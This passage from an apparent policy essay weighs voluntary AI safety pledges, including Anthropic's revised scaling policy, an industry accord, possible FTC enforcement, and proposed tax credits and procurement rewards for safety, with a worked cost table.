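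Anthropic now promises to publish a list of safety goals, which it describes as non-binding, and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models. It keeps its existing protections and will adopt stronger ones if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. This conditional promise is a bit like the commitments in the race model, which stand only if both developers accept them, but there is no joint agreement and no penalty for breaking the promise.

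In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reads the change as Anthropic basically giving up on hard commitments. Williams and Freund worry that the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that others will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances. If the problem is that no company can act alone, they think Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

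On balance, though, Williams and Freund came to see the revision fairly positively. The old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they prefer an honest statement to a pledge that the company wouldn't keep. This is a reasonable defence of the revision, but it makes the original pledge look worse. For more than two years, an overseer who believed the pledge would have relied on a pause that probably wasn't going to happen. The new text can also change, and Anthropic (2026) says it last updated its policy page on 26 May.

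### The case for pledges and the case against

Pledges can take effect quickly. If the accord's signatories meet their first deadline, they will have outside auditors three months after signing, whereas Illinois's compulsory audits don't start until 2028. Pledges also let companies try different methods before lawmakers settle on one, and a company can follow the same pledge in countries with different laws. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg made a more modest case for the accord in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026), calling it "a start" that the whole industry could agree on.

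There is also evidence that a pledge can change what a company does. Anthropic says that, to comply with its own policy, it developed better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It put the stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025, three months before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began and well before SB 53. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and Williams and Freund now count 11 companies with such policies. They add that these policies served as a foundation for SB 53, the EU's rules and New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier models. The Center for AI Safety, in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, had hoped that the 2023 commitments would lead to something binding, and the companies' own policies seem to have helped bring that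 about.

Anthropic's example may not deserve all the credit, because companies also promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would adopt policies of this kind, though that promise was voluntary too.

The main argument against pledges is that companies may keep only those that require little sacrifice. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had been able to build at a reasonable cost and dropped the pledge that might have made it fall behind its competitors. OpenAI publicly committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to its safety team, then gave the team 1% to 2%, according to *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026). These are only two cases, but the condition p × F ≥ G also implies that companies will keep some pledges and break others. When the only sanction is a loss of reputation, it may outweigh a small saving but probably not a lead of several months.

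A pledge can also take the place of a law. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. CBS News reports that Trump signed an order last year that aimed to block state AI safety laws. The accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the promises into law. But a pledge could also make a law easier to pass. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the accord's principles, and companies that have already hired auditors have less reason to fight a law that requires them to do so.

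### The Federal Trade Commission in the background

A company that ignores the accord still faces possible action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection and competition law. The FTC's probe of AI companies is the main federal sanction alongside the accord. Crowell & Moring lists the FTC among the regulators that are becoming more aggressive in investigating alleged harms from AI.

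The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it could bring a case against a company that breaks a public promise. The promise would have to be clear, though, and "will aim to" is not. In deception cases, the FTC can also usually seek fines only after it has obtained an order and the company has broken it, which makes enforcement slow.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the four leaders of the task force that deals with the accord's signatories. He could in principle use the probe to make companies take the deadlines seriously. But the president he serves wants companies to police themselves, so they may not expect him to use it that way.

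The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring thinks may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Agreeing on how to test a model is probably safe for companies, but agreeing to delay one is riskier, even though a joint delay is the kind of agreement that would solve Anthropic's problem.

### Paying companies to be safe

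Neither the accord nor Anthropic's policy offers a company a reward for keeping its pledges. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, proposes several such rewards.

ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) describes a tax credit for research on AI safety. To earn it, a developer would have to spend more on security research than the year before, publish its findings with the sensitive parts removed, and maintain a public Responsible Scaling Policy.

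Arbel suggests that customers could get a credit too, such as 10% of what they pay for an AI service that meets a safety certification. The certification would cover things like resistance to manipulation and safeguards against misuse. In government purchasing, developers that demonstrated leadership in safety would get priority for contracts, quicker security clearances and simpler compliance.

Verifying any of this would be hard. An accountant can check how much a company spent more easily than whether the money went to safety. Arbel concedes that scores on many safety tests rise simply because models become more capable. He describes audit mechanisms in a companion paper, and argues that developers would be irrational to devise elaborate schemes to exploit a modest subsidy. But a developer could exploit it just by relabeling work it had already planned, and one whose safety budget was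 growing anyway would meet ARI's spending condition without changing anything.

Arbel models the customers' credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a credit for research on rare diseases and led to hundreds of approved drugs. Regulators could judge whether each drug worked, but there is no comparable test for whether an AI model is safe. The customers' credit would therefore depend on certifiers, who would face the same pressures as the auditors in Gujarat. Arbel also wants medals and leaderboards for safety, and cites the low injury rates of workplaces in OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs as evidence that recognition works. This evidence is weak because workplaces need a low injury rate to join.

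The argument for rewards is partly political. In April 2026, Arbel saw little support in Washington for mandates, because policymakers viewed AI as a competition with China and the technology lobby resisted even light rules. A tax credit doesn't slow developers down, and a senator can present it as an investment in American leadership. It might also help establish which safety practices count as reasonable care, which would make later mandates more effective. But a credit has to compete for money in the budget, which a mandate mostly doesn't, and by October Congress was considering a mandate.

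The full plan combines rewards with sanctions. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) propose taking tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spending the money on public safety projects. An earlier version, Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), also included penalties for non-compliance. This mix makes more sense than credits alone, because a careless developer would have something to lose, but it would probably also meet the opposition that Arbel hopes rewards can avoid.

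### The cost if every developer qualified

Suppose six developers each raise annual spending on safety research from $200 million to $300 million, and each sell $10 billion of AI services a year to customers who can claim the credit. The table uses a hypothetical rate of 20% for the research credit and Arbel's example of 10% for the customers' credit.

| Reward | Cost per developer | Cost for all six |
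|---|---|---|
| Research credit on the increase only | $20 million | $120 million |
| Research credit on all safety research | $60 million | $360 million |
| Customers' credit | $1 billion | $6 billion |

The research credit costs little but is a weak incentive. A developer would still pay $80 million of every $100 million it spends on research, so the credit changes its decision only if it thinks that research is worth between $80 million and $100 million. A company that skips a safety measure to gain months on a rival is unlikely to fall in that range. Arbel himself has a modest aim for the credit, which is to influence where a research director sends the next team of engineers.

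The baseline, which is the previous year's spending, also causes problems. If the credit covers only the increase, a developer that keeps spending $300 million gets nothing in the second year. If it covers all safety research once spending passes the baseline, spending one extra dollar earns the developer another $60 million.

The customers' credit is a much stronger incentive. It cuts the price customers pay for a certified service by 10%, so a developer that lost its certificate would become about 11% more expensive than certified rivals with the same list price. But if all six developers qualify, none has a price advantage, and the government pays $6 billion a year however little they spent on safety. That amount would triple if sales tripled. The credit also makes AI cheaper to use, which increases demand and could make winning the race more valuable.

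Purchasing preference has the opposite problem. If every developer qualifies, the government can't favor any of them, so the policy costs little but rewards no one. It would be most useful early on, when only one or two developers have adopted a safeguard. Chen and colleagues' switching policy would also use rewards at that stage.

Some weaker rewards already exist. SB 813 lets a developer in California cite its audit in court. The federal research tax credit presumably covers some safety research, but on the same terms as research that makes models more powerful. Federal contracts also give the government leverage over developers, as Arbel illustrates with a recent confrontation between Anthropic and the Department of War. Officials could use that leverage to reward safety, but also to get something else from a developer.
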